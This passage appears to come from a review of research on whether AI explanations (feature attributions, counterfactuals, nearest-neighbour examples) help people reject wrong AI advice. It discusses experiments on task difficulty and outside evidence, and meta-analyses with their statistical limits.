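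Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that such an explanation can't help people detect errors unless they have some knowledge of their own. They give the example of an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the AI highlights "basketball", the alien learns that this string of symbols made the model choose "sports". But the alien still doesn't know whether the article is about sports, so it can do no better than accept the prediction.

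The proof assumes that the model's prediction already makes the best use of everything the model contains. Even then, an explanation can be useful if it reveals a close call and the person has separate evidence. Suppose a judge has independent evidence that cuts the odds of reoffending to a third. If the model puts the chance of reoffending at 51%, the judge should override it, because the combined chance is about 26%. If the model puts it at 95%, the combined chance is still about 86%, so the judge should accept the prediction. A counterfactual showing that a tiny change would flip the prediction could help the judge tell these cases apart. Someone without such evidence should accept both predictions.

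People who know the task can also notice when a model has used an irrelevant feature, or has used a relevant one in the wrong direction. To test how this affects agreement, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 people whether someone earned more than $50,000, given only the person's age and education. A simulated AI gave a prediction and marked one of the two features as more important. The 106 participants who saw the features named only "A" and "B" agreed with 71% of the predictions, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

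Among those who saw the real names, 70 people believed that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income. They agreed with 91% of the AI's predictions when the explanation fitted these beliefs, and with 84% of the same predictions when it contradicted both. The explanation therefore changed people's decisions slightly. The profiles were artificial and had no true incomes, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions people rejected were wrong.

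The account predicts that feature attributions will help people who have sound knowledge of the task. This matches Wang and Yin's results on recidivism and forest cover. It also matches Lai and Tan's results on hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than guessing, and the heatmap left them with little ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) adds some support from medicine. It reports that radiologists identified lung lesions more precisely with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Precision is the share of reported lesions that are real, so it can also rise if radiologists report fewer doubtful ones.

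Knowledge protects people from wrong AI advice only if it conflicts with the explanation for that advice. Even expert birdwatchers found nothing to object to in three photographs of the same wrong species.

### Easy and hard decisions

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of knowledge within a single task. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose among the same five professions as in the think-aloud study. The AI, a logistic regression model, was right on 89% of test cases. One group saw its predictions with LIME highlights, and the other saw only the predictions. The think-aloud study had no such control group, so this experiment is a better test of whether highlights cause overreliance.

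The researchers selected 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant judged nine of them without help and the other five with the AI's prediction, mixed with 14 biographies that the AI got right. The unaided answers served to measure difficulty. If *s* is the share of people who gave the most common answer, then:

difficulty = 1 − (*s* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 80% of people give the same answer, it is 0.25. Scores for the 14 biographies ranged from 0.10 to 0.66.

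People accepted more wrong predictions on harder biographies, whether or not they saw highlights. On easy biographies, those who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who didn't. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies the fitted curves suggest that highlights may have increased overreliance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use highlights to check a prediction only if they more or less know the answer already.

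The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty for acceptance of wrong predictions (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy on the same cases (p = 0.12). When the researchers divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, the effect was not significant in any group. They also didn't analyse responses to correct predictions, so people may have accepted less advice on easy biographies, whether it was correct or wrong.

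This is compatible with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped only on the hardest problems, because the mazes were hard in a different way. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear solution and anyone can see when a path crosses a wall. A biography is hard to classify when it could describe either a teacher or a professor, and rereading it may not settle which. An explanation can save people work on a maze, but highlighting words they have already read in a biography doesn't supply the missing fact about the person.

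Most decisions people want AI advice on, such as diagnoses and loans, are hard in the second sense. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about the subject, such as references to medical literature, instead of describing how the model works.

### Evidence from outside the model

A past case with its true outcome provides this kind of information, but a feature attribution, a counterfactual or an anchor rule describes only the model.

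An invented example shows how much such evidence could help. An AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. It was also wrong about the nearest neighbour in 12 of those 20 cases, but in only 8 of the 80 it gets right. So its advice is wrong in 12 of the 20 cases where it was wrong about the neighbour, or 60%. Where it was right about the neighbour, its advice is wrong in 8 of 80 cases, or 10%. A person can therefore treat a mistake about the neighbour as a warning without knowing anything about the task.

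The benefit depends on two conditions. The AI's errors have to cluster among similar cases, because otherwise a mistaken neighbour says nothing about the present one. The program also has to choose neighbours without regard to whether their outcomes support the AI. Many experiments with examples did not meet the second condition:

| Experiment | What true outcomes could reveal about the advice | Result |
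|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud study, income and biographies | They could contradict the AI | People caught more errors than with LIME |
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | Little, because people always saw one genuine and one deceptive review | No clear sign of better discrimination |
| van der Waa and colleagues, insulin | Nothing, because no example showed similar advice failing | More acceptance, no significant gain in accuracy |
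| Irish clinicians, pregnancy care | Nothing, because the past patient's outcome always matched the prediction | No sign of better discrimination |
| Xu and colleagues, skin conditions | Nothing, because similar images always had the AI's diagnosis | Acceptance of correct and wrong advice rose equally |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Nothing, because people saw only the model's predictions | No measurable effect |
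| Casolin and colleagues, birds | Nothing, because the photographs had no labels | No sign of better discrimination |

The pattern is consistent with examples helping by bringing in outside evidence. The clearest benefit came from the only experiment in the table in which the neighbours' true outcomes could contradict the AI. But that experiment was small and compared neighbours only with LIME, and the experiments also differed in many other ways. A direct test would give all participants the same neighbours and show the true outcomes to a random half of the participants.

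Nguyen and colleagues' results show that examples can also help through their pictures instead of their labels. Their neighbours always came from the category that the AI had predicted, so the labels could never contradict the prediction. People still seemed to catch slightly more errors on everyday objects, because the photographs showed them what the predicted object looks like. The photographs are outside evidence too, but people can use them only if they can see how the object being classified differs from the ones shown. A row of figures about a past borrower is harder to compare with a new case.

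Other explanation types could also include outside evidence. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate a model is when it relies on a particular feature. For example, a display might show that the model is right 90% of the time when the word "Chicago" strongly influences its judgement of a hotel review. For a rule, the display could similarly show how often the AI was right in past cases that the rule covered. Anchor precision doesn't provide this, because it measures how often the model gives the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

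### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The ones described here measure effects as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread among individuals. If people's accuracy typically varies by about 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of one percentage point.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers nine articles. Across eleven comparisons of advice with explanations against advice alone, the average effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The researchers expected the true effect in a new study to lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations might help or harm.

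They did not calculate averages by explanation type, and two of the 11 comparisons tested confidence scores instead of explanations as defined here. Individual results also differed in direction. The anchor rules of Alufaisan and colleagues had an effect of −0.55 on recidivism predictions and +0.28 on income predictions.

The largest effect was 1.36, for examples in the insulin experiment. It comes from comparing 15 people with only 8, because the meta-analysis split one control group between two comparisons. Its confidence interval is entirely above zero, although the original experiment found no significant gain in accuracy. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues had to calculate the spread among participants from published margins of error, and may have underestimated it for this experiment.

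A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), does compare explanation types. It included 27 articles, and its comparison between explained and unexplained advice covered 7,706 participants. The overall effect was 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

| Explanation type | Average effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
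|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and anchor rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but this doesn't show that they work best. Their interval is narrower than those of the other types, and the differences between types were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag also puts counterfactuals and anchor rules in one category, so the analysis can't compare them with each other.

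Even the small overall benefit may be an overestimate. Studies with a low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant.

Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form fits the kind of thinking a task requires, so no type is best for every task. The results are consistent with this idea, but it doesn't predict which type will fit which task.

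*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis of when people and AI should work together at all, which is a broader question than which type of explanation helps people reject wrong advice.

### Why averages can't settle the question

Haag measured accuracy, so its overall effect of 0.09 doesn't show whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. If the standard deviation of individual accuracy is 10 points, that effect is a gain of 0.9 points. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people could gain this much by accepting 1.5 points more of all its advice, right and wrong alike. They could also gain it if the gap between how often they accept right and wrong advice grew by 2.8 points while their overall acceptance stayed the same.

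*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a small overall gain in accuracy with explanations, but the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.39). A meta-analysis of accuracy would also count this gain as a benefit of explanations.

Differences in the AI's accuracy make studies harder to combine. On a task with two possible answers, an explanation that makes people accept more advice, good or bad, raises their accuracy if the AI is usually right and lowers it if the AI is usually wrong. A meta-analysis would treat these as conflicting results, although people behaved the same way each time. Haag could not adjust for the AI's accuracy because most studies either did not report the relevant measures or were too similar to compare.

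Researchers' choice of cases has the same effect. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues' data on dogs support or weaken the case for examples, depending on the share of wrong labels.

Pooling by type also hides differences within each type. Haag's category of examples combines those that show true outcomes with those that don't. The meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support. That rule would leave the think-aloud study, the best evidence for neighbours with true outcomes, out of the average for examples.

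Analysing acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately would solve some of these problems, but many experiments contain very few wrong predictions. Participants saw two in the skin experiment, three in Cau and Spano's loan experiment and five in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues. Adding participants doesn't help much, because they all judge the same few errors. Suppose the effect of an explanation on acceptance of wrong advice typically varies by 15 points from one AI error to another. The average effect then has a standard error of almost 9 points with three errors and more than 4 points with 12, however many people take part.
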